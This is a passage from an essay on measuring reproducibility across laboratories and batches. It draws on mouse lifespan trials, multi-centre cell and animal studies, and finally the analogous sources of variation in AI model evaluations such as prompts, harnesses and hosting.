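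The sites practically agree if τ is 6 days, but if τ is 480 days, the drug's effects at two sites would differ by about 540 days on average. That is hardly believable for animals that live about two and a half years. So a biologist who has never seen the data already knows that τ is unlikely to be that large, and the standard calculation leaves this knowledge out.

A Bayesian analysis can include such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for τ that the researcher sets down before looking at the results. The data then shift that distribution. With three sites they cannot shift it far, so the prior largely determines the forecast. An extreme case, in which the researcher claims to know τ exactly, shows how much is at stake:

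| Assumed τ (days) | 95% interval for the effect at a new site (days) | Chance of a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −40 to +180 | 89% |
| 65 | −100 to +240 | 79% |
| 100 | −170 to +310 | 71% |

All three intervals are much narrower than −310 to +450. The narrowing comes from the assumption about τ, so a researcher who uses a prior should say where the prior came from and show how the forecast changes under other reasonable choices.

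### Hierarchical models

Souto-Maior's *Extraordinarily corrupt or statistically commonplace* uses a hierarchical model, which has one level for measurements and another for the true effects of whole experiments. The random-effects analysis of the mice is a simple example. Fitting both levels together also improves the estimate for each site by pulling it toward the average, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. In the mouse trial, true differences between sites account for about 73% of the variance in the measured effects. A site that measured 150 days would therefore have a best estimate of about 129 days, which is the average of 70 days plus 73% of the 80-day difference.

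However, the extra level adds no experiments. Souto-Maior's experiment on sleep and gene activity produced 312 samples but contained only two repeats, so the variance between repeats for any single gene is estimated from one comparison. If the repeats are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from less than half the observed value to about 32 times it. Souto-Maior acknowledges that greater precision at the upper level requires more repeats.

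According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one of the two referees, a biostatistician, doubted that the article filled any gap and noted that researchers already combine studies through meta-analysis. Both referees asked for simulations, but the published article has none. The editor accepted it to support open debate, despite the biostatistician's continuing objections. The biostatistician was right that the statistics are not new, but that is no reason to distrust them. Simulations would, however, have shown readers how poorly the method performs with two or three repeats.

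Souto-Maior also argues that different experiments can inform the same upper-level distribution if they share some processes. This suggests that when there are too few batches, researchers could estimate the variation between laboratories from other studies.

### Borrowing the variance from other studies

Simkus and colleagues describe how Kafkafi and others applied this idea to mouse genetics. Researchers first measure several strains of mice in several laboratories and estimate how much the differences between strains vary between laboratories. A laboratory that has run its own experiment only once can then add this variance to the variance among its animals before testing its result, which gives a "genotype-by-laboratory adjusted" p-value.

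The adjustment can be large. Suppose one laboratory tests a lifespan drug on 73 treated and 73 control mice and measures a gain of 100 days. With the scatter seen in the Interventions Testing Program, the standard error is 39 days and p is about 0.01. If the laboratory includes a τ of 65 days taken from other data, the standard error becomes √(39² + 65²), or about 76 days, and p rises to 0.19. The laboratory could not have estimated τ from its own experiment, because τ measures variation between laboratories.

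Simkus and colleagues find the method appealing at first sight but question whether anyone can estimate the borrowed variance accurately enough to trust it. Animal results also depend on who runs the experiment and on the time of day or year. They also mistakenly say that the adjusted p-value indicates the probability of replicating a result in other laboratories, an error they warn against elsewhere in the same review. Even after adjustment, a p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no average effect.

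A natural source of borrowed variance for 17-alpha-estradiol would be other drugs tested at the same three sites, but drugs compared with the same control mice do not give independent estimates. If the Texas controls died early, every drug in that year's trial would look better in Texas. Testing whether borrowed variances improve predictions requires results from further laboratories.

Some experiments can borrow information from their own data because they measure thousands of things at once. *A Statistical Framework for Measuring Reproducibility and Replicability of High-Throughput Experiments* (Ranalli, Lyu and colleagues) analyses studies in which several laboratories each run several replicates and score the same long list of candidates, such as possible binding sites for a protein. Its model treats each candidate as either a genuine signal or noise. A genuine signal may show up consistently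 in one laboratory's replicates but not in another's, for instance because one replicate had too little data.

The model pools all the candidates to estimate how common each case is. It uses only their ranks, so laboratories can measure on different scales. It gives each candidate one probability of being noise, based on all the laboratories, and a separate probability for each laboratory that a genuine signal was inconsistent there. An older method, the irreproducible discovery rate, treats all replicates as exchangeable. Ranalli and colleagues object that replicates from the same laboratory usually resemble each other more than replicates from different laboratories, and that the older method cannot show which kind of disagreement is present.

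Their model assumes that noise is independent across all replicates, including those from the same laboratory, which can fail when replicates share biological material. *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (2026) tests the assumption with genetic changes that should have no effect, such as switching off genes that T cells do not use. The researchers split the cells carrying each change into two random halves and compared each half with control cells. For more than half of these inactive changes, the two halves agreed, both in T cells from donors and in laboratory cell lines, and using more cells did not remove the problem. Cells descended from the same parent had ended up in both halves, so the halves shared those cells' peculiarities.

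### Counting agreements in sign

Having this many measurements also makes it possible to assess reproducibility from only two replicates. *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Cell-Perturbation Experiments* (Loper et al., 2022) proposes the Reproducible Sign Rate, the proportion of an experiment's discoveries that should reappear with the same sign in a future replicate. A discovery here is a claim about direction, for example that a drug makes a gene more active. If a first replicate yields 1,000 such claims and a second shows the same direction for 900 of them, the estimated rate is 90%.

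This is consistent with the finding that two batches give almost no information about τ. Although two replicates give little information about the stability of any one gene, 1,000 comparisons can give a good estimate of the proportion of genes that change direction. The method needs many outcomes, so it cannot help with the mouse trial, which has only one. Even if a drug had no effect, its measured effect would have the same sign at all three sites a quarter of the time.

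The precision of the estimate depends on how many genes vary independently. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, puts the margin of error for 1,000 independent comparisons at about 4 percentage points (one-sided, with 95% confidence). But genes often rise and fall together. If the 1,000 genes formed 50 groups of 20 that moved as one, the margin would be about 17 points. *Model-Free Error Assessment for Breadth-First Studies, with Applications to Cell-Perturbation Experiments* (2022), the revised version of the paper, develops tighter bounds of this type for a closely related measure, the cross-replicate sign error rate. It applies this measure to cell experiments and finds that existing methods of error control let through more errors than intended in some cases and were needlessly strict in others.

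The disagreement rate also limits how many of the first replicate's signs can be wrong, provided the second replicate is independent of the first and has at least an even chance of getting each gene's direction right. On average, the second replicate will then differ from the first on at least half of the signs the first got wrong, so the proportion of wrong signs is at most twice the expected disagreement rate. For example, 10% disagreement means that no more than about 20% of the signs are wrong.

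Stronger assumptions give a lower figure. *Multivariate phenotype analysis enables genome-wide inference of mammalian gene function* uses mice with one gene disabled and compares significant results from pairs of laboratories. If one laboratory reports an increase and the other a decrease, at least one must be wrong. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that each laboratory is wrong independently with the same probability f, so they disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). If they disagree 10% of the time, f is about 5%.

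Both calculations fail if the two replicates share a bias. A contaminated reagent could push the same genes in the wrong direction twice, and the agreement would look like evidence that the signs were right. The choice of genes can also inflate the agreement rate. If a researcher keeps only the genes on which both replicates agree, the rate is 100% by construction, so the researcher has to choose the genes using the first replicate alone.

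The source of the second replicate also determines what the rate can predict. Two replicates from one laboratory can predict a third from that laboratory, but predicting another laboratory's results requires a replicate from another laboratory. Even then, 1,000 genes measured at two laboratories are a sample of only two laboratories. If the second laboratory was unusually careless, its carelessness affects all 1,000 comparisons at once, and the margin of 4 points no longer applies.

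Agreement in sign is a lenient standard. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* examines 16 collections of research results from different fields, in which most statistically significant findings appear to have the right sign. This is compatible with the low replication rates in biology and social science, because a repeat that finds a much smaller effect in the same direction can still fail by other criteria.

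### Probabilities computed from one sample

Several methods estimate reproducibility from a single experiment with no batches. Simkus and colleagues trace the idea to Steven Goodman, who defined the replication probability as the chance that repeating the experiment under identical conditions, with the same sample size, would give another significant result in the same direction.

The simplest version, the estimated power approach, assumes that the true effect equals the measured one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a result with p exactly 0.05 is on the threshold, so half of all exact repeats would be significant. The chance that a repeat is significant rises to 73% for a p-value of 0.01 and 97% for 0.0001. Simkus and colleagues quote the 73% and 97% figures from the literature and say it is unclear where they came from, but they match the results of the estimated power approach.

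For the mouse trial, this approach gives an 87% chance that a second trial with 438 mice would be significant in the same direction. Allowing for error in the estimate of 70 days lowers the chance to 78%. Both figures are for a repeat at the same three sites, assuming the same true effects. For a trial of the same size at three new sites, the random-effects forecast is 64%.

Peter Killeen's p-rep is meant to give the probability of an easier outcome, that a repeat will have the same sign. The formula is 1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))^(2/3)], which gives 98% for the mouse trial's p-value of 0.002. Critics have found errors in its derivation, including confusion between one-sided and two-sided p-values, but using the one-sided value here raises the result only to 99%. P-rep's omission of site differences matters much more, since the random-effects forecast, which includes them, is 81% for three new sites.

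A prediction interval proposed by Patil and others, and reviewed by Simkus and colleagues, also has no term for differences between laboratories. It allows for sampling error in both the original study and the repeat. If an original study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.25, a repeat of the same size should fall between about −0.03 and 0.49. A repeat outside the interval may reflect a real difference in conditions rather than a false original claim.

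Simkus and colleagues prefer nonparametric predictive inference, which assumes only that future observations are exchangeable with those already seen. Four measurements divide the number line into five intervals, and a fifth measurement is equally likely to fall in each. The method extends this to a whole future sample by treating every ordering of the new values among the old ones as equally likely. With four old and four new values there are 70 orderings, and with ten of each there are 184,756, so larger samples require simulation. The method doesn't specify where a value falls within its interval, so some orderings leave the test result undecided. It therefore gives a lower and an upper probability that the future sample leads to the same conclusion. The lower one counts only the orderings that must lead to that conclusion, and the upper one also counts those that might.

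This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but all the information still comes from a single experiment. Simkus and colleagues state that their method covers only repeats under identical conditions. They accept exchangeability for a new study by the same team in the same laboratory, consider it arguable for another laboratory using the same methods, and reject it when the methods change. Even the first case is doubtful in biology. If a drug works on Monday and not on Tuesday, Monday's measurements are not exchangeable with Tuesday's, even though the same team made both.

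Jeff Miller, another critic whom Simkus and colleagues discuss, advised against estimating replication probabilities because the original data contain too little information. He distinguished between repeats by one researcher under the same conditions and repeats by different teams under varying conditions. Simkus and colleagues reply that the original data must contain some useful information. They are right about sampling error, which can be estimated from the scatter among measurements, but an experiment run in one batch provides no information about how its effect would vary between teams.

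Their method becomes more useful for this purpose if sites, rather than individual mice, are treated as the exchangeable units. Given the three increases in median lifespan, a fourth site's increase is equally likely to fall below 21 days, between 21 and 24, between 24 and 196, or above 196. Only the first interval contains negative values, so the chance of a positive effect is between 75% and 100%. If the Jackson Laboratory's effect had been slightly negative, which is possible given that Lazic found no effect there, the range would be 50% to 75%. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, if all b sites show a benefit, the chance that the next one will too is only guaranteed to be at least b/(b + 1), so a guarantee of 95% would take 19 sites.

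## How well within-study spread has predicted other laboratories' results

The forecast for a fourth site used a trial that had already run at three. Most studies run at only one site, and their replicates share a building, a team and often a stock of cells or animals. These shared factors affect all the replicates alike, so they don't show up in the differences between replicates. How much this matters depends on how much variation those factors cause, which only results from several laboratories can show.

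### How shared conditions hide variation

Let x_i be the result of replicate i in one laboratory:

x_i = μ + s + e_i

Here μ is the average over all laboratories, s is a deviation from μ shared by every replicate in this laboratory, and e_i is the replicate's own deviation. Suppose a single result from a randomly chosen laboratory has variance σ², and a proportion r of that variance comes from s. Then s has variance rσ² and e_i has variance (1 − r)σ². The proportion r is also the correlation between two replicates from the same laboratory.

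The gap between two replicates is e_1 − e_2, because s cancels. The sample variance depends only on such gaps, so on average

observed variance = (1 − r)σ²

Averaging the replicates does not remove s either. The mean of n replicates has

variance of the mean = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

This never falls below rσ², however many replicates the laboratory runs.

Suppose the true standard deviation is 2, the correlation between replicates (r) is 0.6 and there are five replicates. The observed variance is then about 1.6 instead of 4. A researcher who assumes the replicates are independent gets a standard error of √(1.6/5), or 0.57, but the real standard error is √(2.4 + 1.6/5), or 1.65. If the results are normally distributed, the researcher's 95% confidence interval contains the true mean only about 60% of the time.

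Adding replicates makes the interval more misleading. With 20 replicates, the calculated standard error falls to 0.28 but the true standard error falls only to 1.57, so the 95% interval contains the true mean about 29% of the time.

A researcher can't detect this from the five results alone, because independent replicates with a true variance of 1.6 would look the same. But a researcher who knows r from other laboratories' data can recover σ² by dividing the observed variance by 1 − r. In the earlier illustration of the ISO model, the variance was 9 between laboratories and 4 within them, so r was 9/13, or about 0.69.

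The same formulas apply when each x_i is a measured treatment effect and s is the laboratory's departure from the average effect. Using more animals per replicate shrinks e_i but does not change s, so r rises.

### Repeats in the same laboratory

If the next repeat is in the same laboratory, much of s stays the same, so the spread of the replicates should be a reasonable guide. Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) tested this over two years in *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, measuring how eight drugs affected the growth of a line of human breast cells, scored from −1 to 1.

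One research centre repeated the measurements two years after its first round, using new batches of plates, growth medium and serum, and cells from separate frozen stocks. An experienced scientist got results indistinguishable from their own first-round results. A newly hired colleague who had never run such an assay got a mean standard error of 0.012 across three repeats of the experiment, compared with 0.015 across all the scientists over the whole two years. The spread of the newcomer's repeats was therefore a good guide to how much the centre's results would vary with other staff and materials, as long as it kept the same protocol and robots.

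Animals are harder to keep constant. In the study of mini-experiments mentioned earlier, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues compared four types of mouse on 16 measures of behaviour and physiology. They ran the conventional experiment four times in one laboratory over a year and a half, using nine mice of each type each time. The difference between types changed significantly between repeats in only four of the 96 combinations of measure and pair of types, which chance alone could produce at the 5% level. However, for levels of a stress hormone, two of the repeats gave differences in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. With nine mice per type, the experiment could also have missed smaller changes.

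The researchers also ran four repeats of another version, which split the nine mice into three groups of three and tested the groups at different times of year. In the formula, this turns part of s into e_i, because conditions that would have affected all nine mice now affect only three. The results were more consistent for three of the six pairs of types. For the other three pairs, both versions were fairly consistent.

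They measured consistency by the p-value for the interaction between mouse type and repeat, treating a higher value as better. This is a weakness because noisier data also give higher p-values. However, for two of the pairs, the split version also came closer to the overall result on a separate measure, which counted how often each repeat got both the size and the significance of the difference right.

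All of this took place in one laboratory. Karp and colleagues used the same idea in their multi-batch cancer experiments, and they likewise claimed better replicability only "for a defined environment".

### Repeats in other laboratories

In Niepel and colleagues' first attempt to compare centres, five centres received identical cells, drugs and supplements, along with a detailed protocol. Their estimates of the concentration at which a drug halves the cells' growth rate still differed by up to 200-fold. Repeats at the first centre agreed closely, so their spread would not have predicted this disagreement.

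The researchers traced much of the disagreement to choices that each laboratory had made once and applied to all its replicates. One centre had estimated the number of living cells from their ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, instead of counting them under a microscope. The lowest growth scores from the two methods differed by 0.61 for the drug etoposide but only 0.03 for neratinib, so comparing each drug with a control from the same centre could not correct for the change of method. At another centre, image-processing software counted dead cells as living. Genetic differences between stocks of the cells, which the researchers had expected to be important, mattered less than moving a single stock from one centre to another.

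After this investigation, the centres repeated the measurements. The standard error between centres was about twice that within the first centre. If the standard deviations had the same ratio, the total variance was four times the variance within a centre, and r was about 0.75. One centre still used the ATP method. Its results varied little between occasions but deviated more from the first centre's, as the formula predicts when replicates share an error.

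A ratio of about two is also common in analytical chemistry. In a collaborative trial, many laboratories analyse portions of the same material by the same method, and the organisers compare the spread within laboratories (repeatability) with the spread across them (reproducibility). The chemist William Horwitz compiled results from many such trials and found that the standard deviation within laboratories was usually between half and two-thirds of the standard deviation across them, which corresponds to an r between 0.56 and 0.75. Practised analysts were using established methods in these trials, so a new biological assay is unlikely to do better.

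Even separate laboratories can share an error, in which case the spread between their results gives only a lower bound on the uncertainty. Several measurements of the speed of light between the late 1920s and 1941 clustered around 299,775 kilometres per second. In a 1941 review, Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 with an uncertainty of 4. The accepted value is 299,792, which differs from his by four times the stated uncertainty. Several of the teams had used the same kind of electro-optical shutter, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

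Mouse experiments can show whether results vary more between experimenters or between laboratories. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022) had four experimenters in each of three laboratories, in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück, run the same comparison of two mouse strains. Each experimenter tested up to 12 mice per strain in a separate batch. The researchers expected the experimenter to be the main source of variation, because earlier work on pain in mice had found that the person running the test mattered more than any other known factor.

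The laboratory accounted for a median of 25% of the variance across ten measures, and the experimenter for 5%. On these figures, a laboratory that estimated its reproducibility from the differences between its own four experimenters would have captured about a sixth of the variance that came from laboratories and experimenters together. That fraction is rough, because the percentages include general differences in level between laboratories, which cancel when one compares strains, and because with only three laboratories some of the confidence intervals run from near zero to 100%. But the laboratory mattered more than the experimenter for nine of the ten measures.

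The strain differences also varied between the three laboratories, even though all three followed the same test protocols and bought their mice from the same supplier. For half of the measures, at least two laboratories had confidence intervals that did not overlap. In another example of Yates's reversal, mice of the first strain reared up on their hind legs less often than mice of the second in one laboratory and more often in another, while the third found no difference.

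Von Kortzfleisch and colleagues then tested whether sharing the work among three experimenters would bring a laboratory's results closer to those of the others. They compared experiments in which one person tested 12 mice per strain with experiments of the same size assembled from three people's batches. Using several experimenters did not significantly improve agreement between laboratories. When the researchers repeated the analysis with ten other ways of assigning experimenters to the two designs, only one gave a significant improvement in consistency. With only ten measures, the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. But there is good reason to expect little from this strategy, because experimenters contribute only 5% of the variance, and varying them can do little about the 25% that remains fixed.

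Laboratories also disagreed in experiments on insects, which were kept under simpler conditions. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025) reports three experiments with four outcomes and 12 laboratory results. Ten of the 12 agreed with the overall result on whether the treatment had a significant effect, but only seven were also accurate about its size. The overall result included each laboratory's own data, which makes agreement somewhat more likely.

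### How often a single laboratory's interval is right

A confidence interval from one laboratory should contain the average effect across laboratories 95% of the time. *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) measured how often it does by simulating experiments based on 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments. The main example was cooling the body after a stroke, which 50 studies had tested. Cooling reduced the volume of damaged brain tissue by 47.8% on average, and the paper treated this figure as the true effect.

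For each simulated experiment, they picked one of the 50 studies at random and generated 12 treated and 12 control animals with that study's means and standard deviations. They calculated a 95% confidence interval and checked whether it contained 47.8%. They did this 100,000 times. They then drew the same total of 24 animals from two, three or four studies instead of one.

| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | 95% intervals that contained the average effect | Experiments that missed the effect |
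|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

For a single laboratory, a rate of 48% implies that the real standard error was roughly three times the calculated one, about the same as in the example with five correlated replicates. Adding a second laboratory made the largest difference. The other 12 treatments showed the same pattern. Across all 13 treatments, a median of 85% of the variation in results came from differences between studies rather than sampling error.

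Larger samples from one laboratory made the intervals less reliable. With more animals, the estimate comes closer to the true effect in that laboratory and, if anything, slightly closer to the average effect elsewhere. But the interval around the estimate shrinks much faster, so it excludes that average more often. Voelkl and colleagues' description of the estimates as becoming "less accurate" is therefore misleading.

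When there are very few animals, multi-laboratory designs are more likely to miss an effect than single-laboratory ones. Dividing 12 animals among three laboratories raised the proportion of experiments that missed the effect from 30% to 36%.

The simulation probably exaggerates how much laboratories would differ if they all used one protocol. The 50 studies also differed in species, strain and procedure, and the simulation counts these differences as variation between laboratories. Its figures are more relevant to a reader comparing a published result with the rest of the literature than to a team planning to repeat an experiment exactly.

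### Testing a borrowed variance

If r cannot be estimated from one laboratory's data, the missing variance has to come from other data, as in Kafkafi's adjustment for mouse experiments. He first demonstrated the adjustment on a closely coordinated group of laboratories, using the group's own data to adjust its results. Jaljuli, Kafkafi and colleagues (2023) tried it on studies by laboratories that had worked independently, in *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved*.

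They express the borrowed quantity as a ratio, γ. This is the standard deviation of the genotype-by-laboratory interaction divided by the standard deviation among animals of the same genotype in the same laboratory. As a ratio it has no units, so it can carry over from a laboratory that measures distance in centimetres to one that uses inches. With n animals of each genotype, the adjusted standard error of the difference between two genotypes is

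σ × √(2/n + 2γ²)

where σ is the standard deviation among animals. For the body weight of female mice, γ was 0.57. Even an unlimited number of mice in one laboratory would then predict the average difference across laboratories no better than three mice of each genotype would if laboratories did not differ. For the distance a mouse travels in an open arena, γ was about 1, and the equivalent number is one mouse of each genotype.

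The researchers repeated 152 comparisons from five published studies in three laboratories, one at the Jackson Laboratory and two at Tel Aviv University, without strict coordination. They called a difference replicable if it was significant in a random-effects analysis of the three laboratories, and 53 of the 152 met that standard. They then checked which original results would have been significant with the adjustment, taking γ first from their own three laboratories and then from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, a separate group of laboratories with data for 92 of the comparisons.

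| Comparisons | Test applied to the original result | Significant results | Of these, replicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 152 | p < 0.05 | 105 | 46 (44%) |
| All 152 | p < 0.005 | 62 | 38 (61%) |
| All 152 | Adjusted, γ from the three laboratories | 47 | 35 (74%) |
| 92 | p < 0.05 | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| 92 | Adjusted, γ from the consortium | 43 | 29 (67%) |

Jaljuli and colleagues emphasise the proportion of non-replicable differences that had been significant in the original study. This fell from 60% to 12% with γ from the three laboratories, and from 51% to 24% with γ from the consortium. The percentages in the table are more useful for deciding whether to believe a significant result.

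The 74% is too favourable because the same three laboratories supplied γ and judged the results. If they happened to disagree strongly about some measure, that disagreement would both enlarge the adjustment and make the differences count as non-replicable. Adjusting with the consortium's figures avoids this problem. It gave a smaller improvement, from 50% to 67%, and rejected only one replicable result. The consortium's laboratories follow similar protocols, so its estimates of γ tend to be smaller than those from laboratories that work separately. On the same 92 comparisons, adjusting with γ from the three laboratories removed more of the non-replicable results but also rejected about a third of the replicable ones that had been significant.

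A simpler remedy is to require a lower p-value in every study. On the 152 comparisons, a threshold of 0.005 kept slightly more replicable results than the adjustment did, but twice as many non-replicable ones. An adjustment can do better because it is stricter with measures that vary more between laboratories, such as distance travelled. However, γ came from the same laboratories whose data were used to judge which results were replicable, so this comparison does not show that a fully independent adjustment would beat the lower threshold.

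"Non-replicable" is a strong word for a difference that was not significant in three laboratories, because some of those differences are probably real but too small for the experiment to detect. The 152 comparisons also overlap, since the same group of mice can appear in several of them, so they provide less evidence than 152 independent comparisons would. There is even less evidence for drugs. In the combined tests of the antidepressant fluoxetine, only 13 results were replicable. The original study had found three of them significant, and one remained significant after the adjustment.

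The adjustment did not use differences between batches within the original studies. Its success supports using a variance from other laboratories, but does not test Lazic's suggestion that a treatment effect that varies between batches within a study is more likely to fail to replicate elsewhere. A direct test would need many studies that reported the treatment effect in each batch and that other laboratories then repeated. Jaljuli and colleagues doubt that a single study could ever be enough to assess replicability, because replicability concerns how a study's result relates to the results of other studies.

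### Later trials of 17-alpha-estradiol

After the mouse trial whose result Lazic judged not reproducible across sites, the Interventions Testing Program tested the drug again at the same three sites, in mice born two years later. It published the results in 2016, but Lazic's 2025 article does not discuss them.

The Mouse Phenome Database's *ITP survival analysis* of the first trial lists 143 treated and 295 control males, which add up to Lazic's total of 438. Each site had about twice as many control mice as treated mice, so the slightly higher estimates given earlier for unequal groups are better.

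The mice in both trials began treatment at 10 months old, but the second trial used three times the dose, 14.4 parts per million in the food instead of 4.8. The Mouse Phenome Database's *ITP survival analysis* of that trial gives the later figures in this table.

| Site | Control median, first trial (days) | Gain with the drug | Control median, second trial (days) | Gain with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
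| Jackson Laboratory | 807 | 21 (3%) | 763 | 197 (26%) |
| Michigan | 925 | 24 (3%) | 860 | 80 (9%) |
| Texas | 704 | 196 (28%) | 715 | 161 (23%) |

Strong and colleagues reported that males given the higher dose lived significantly longer at all three sites. The gain at the Jackson Laboratory, which had been the smallest in the first trial, was the largest in the second. The second trial therefore contradicted any inference from the first that the drug works only in Texas.

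Because the dose changed, the second trial is not a clean test of Lazic's verdict. He analysed the results for 4.8 parts per million, and that dose may do little at the Jackson Laboratory or in Michigan. But if a higher dose acts the same way at every site, it cannot fully explain the change in results, because the gain in Texas did not increase. Some other difference between the trials may have mattered at particular sites, or chance may have exaggerated the differences between sites in the first trial. With groups of this size, the gain in median lifespan at one site has a standard error of roughly 50 days. The standard deviation of the gains across sites was about 100 days in the first trial and about 60 days in the second, so sampling error could account for most of the spread in the second.

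Together, the two trials are consistent with the earlier suggestion that the drug helps most where untreated males die young. The drug added 161 to 197 days in the three cases where control mice had a median lifespan below 800 days, and 21 to 80 days in the three where they lived longer. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because a control group that dies early by chance makes the drug look better. The higher dose also seems to have helped the longest-lived mice. The age by which 90% of males had died rose by 15% across the three sites (p < 0.0001), compared with a non-significant 5% in the first trial. Preventing early deaths would not alone produce this increase.

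The random-effects forecast from the first trial was −310 to +450 days at a comparable new site. It was compatible with all of these results, but only because it was so wide. The interaction test correctly detected differences between the sites in that trial, but each site had only one cohort of mice, so the test could not show whether those differences would last.

*17‐a‐estradiol late in life extends lifespan in aging UM‐HET3 male mice* (Harrison, Strong and colleagues, 2021) later found that the drug also lengthens males' lives when treatment starts late in life. The benefit to male mice has therefore held up under changes in both dose and starting age, even though the first trial's results by site poorly predicted where it would appear.

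## What corresponds to a batch and an effect in an AI evaluation

In the mouse trials, the effect was the difference in lifespan between treated and control mice, and the batches were the three sites. An AI evaluation usually compares two models, with one in place of the drug and the other in place of the control diet. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a score usually means little until it is compared with another model's. The effect is therefore the difference between the two models' scores. The batches are the conditions under which both models take the test, such as the wording of the instructions or the company that hosts the models.

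### Conditions that can serve as batches

Each condition has levels, such as the particular prompts or harnesses used. Some levels arise by chance, while researchers loosely sample others from a range of reasonable options and choose the rest deliberately. Items and levels are crossed if every item is run at every level, and a level is nested in an item if it is used only with that item.

| Condition | How its levels arise | Relation to the items | Rough counterpart in biology |
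|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Random by construction, at temperatures above zero | Nested, because each answer belongs to one item | Measuring the same animal again |
| Sampling seed | Random by construction | Nested, even if every item gets the same seed number | Measuring the same animal again |
| Prompt variant | Loosely sampled by the evaluator | Crossed | Day or operator |
| Hardware | Deliberately chosen, or whatever the host assigns | Crossed only if every item runs on every type | Instrument or incubator |
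| Hosting provider | Deliberately chosen from a short list | Crossed | Laboratory |
| Harness | Deliberately chosen | Crossed | Laboratory protocol |
| Training seed | Random by construction, but usually only one per model | Crossed | Individual animal |

Runs are usually nested within items, even though every item appears in every run, because a model's answer to item 5 on run 1 is no more related to its answer to item 6 on run 1 than to its answer to item 6 on run 2. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, therefore nests runs within each combination of response, prompt and model. The exception is a disturbance that lasts for a whole pass. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran six AI agents (models that act through tools) ten times each on a benchmark of software bugs, names tool execution and timing as possible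 sources of variation besides token sampling. If a slow server lowered many scores in the same pass, it would affect that run the way a bad day affects a cell experiment.

An evaluator can treat prompt variants as a sample if they are exchangeable, even though nobody draws them at random. Kishore treats a paraphrase that adds a scoring criterion as a different instrument. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, four of Messing's variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences related to the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth failed the requirement because it left out the instruction to answer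 with a letter, and many responses broke off partway. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%.

Hardware settings are usually deliberate choices. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, under six settings for computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% when each task's specified limits were strictly enforced to 0.5% when there was no cap. The six settings form a scale, like doses of a drug, so it would make little sense to treat them as a random sample.

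Running every model with every provider and harness is often harder than running every model on every item. Some companies offer a model only on their own servers, and some build a harness around their own models. Comparing model A in its maker's harness with model B in its maker's harness is like running all the treated dishes on Monday and all the controls on Tuesday. The comparison can show which complete product did better, but it cannot separate the model's effect from the harness's.

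The training seed sets the random choices made during training, so each new seed produces a new model. This matters for claims about training methods, but not for a buyer choosing between two existing models. A researcher who trains one model with each of two methods and claims that one method is better has an N of one per group, however many items the models answer. Weighing one male and one female mouse brain five times each to compare the sexes is the same mistake. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that researchers could in theory measure the noise from training seeds by repeating the training.

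### Changes in score and changes in the comparison

The model for treatments and batches carries over directly. Under condition c, the score of model m is

score = μ + α_m + β_c + (αβ)_mc + error

where α_m is the model's general advantage, β_c is the general effect of the condition, and (αβ)_mc is the model-by-condition interaction. Subtracting model B's score from model A's under the same condition removes β_c and leaves the interaction, as it did for drugs and sites.

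| | Equal shift: prompt 1 | Equal shift: prompt 2 | Interaction: prompt 1 | Interaction: prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 64% | 70% | 64% |
| Model B | 62% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| A minus B (points) | +8 | +8 | +8 | −2 |

In the first case, prompt 2 lowers both scores by 6 points, so the gap between the models stays the same. Anyone who quotes model A's score still needs to say which prompt produced it. In the second case, the lead averages 3 points but is not 3 points under either prompt, and an evaluator who had tried only one prompt could not tell that the lead depends on the prompt.

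Four single scores cannot establish an interaction, because they contain run-to-run error. If each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the change in the lead from +8 to −2 would have a standard error of 6 points, and chance could easily produce it. Distinguishing an interaction from this error requires several runs of each model under each prompt, just as a cell experiment needs at least two dishes for each combination of treatment and day.

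A revision of Terminal-Bench came close to an equal shift. *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. After its fixes, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, and the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.958. The overall order therefore changed little, but neighbours can still swap places when the correlation across a wide field is high. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports such swaps among 15 models tested with three prompts of increasing specificity. Average scores rose, and the best and worst groups stayed apart. The median model's score moved by 0.034, which was small compared with the spread of 0.242 across models but enough to reorder the middle of the table, where scores were close.

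Prompts that help some models more than others can also change the rankings and the size of the leader's margin. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), the best-performing prompt raised accuracy by 6% on average across six models but helped the reasoning model o3 Mini less than most. Rankings changed on five of seven benchmarks, and o3 Mini's 6-point lead over the runner-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shrank.

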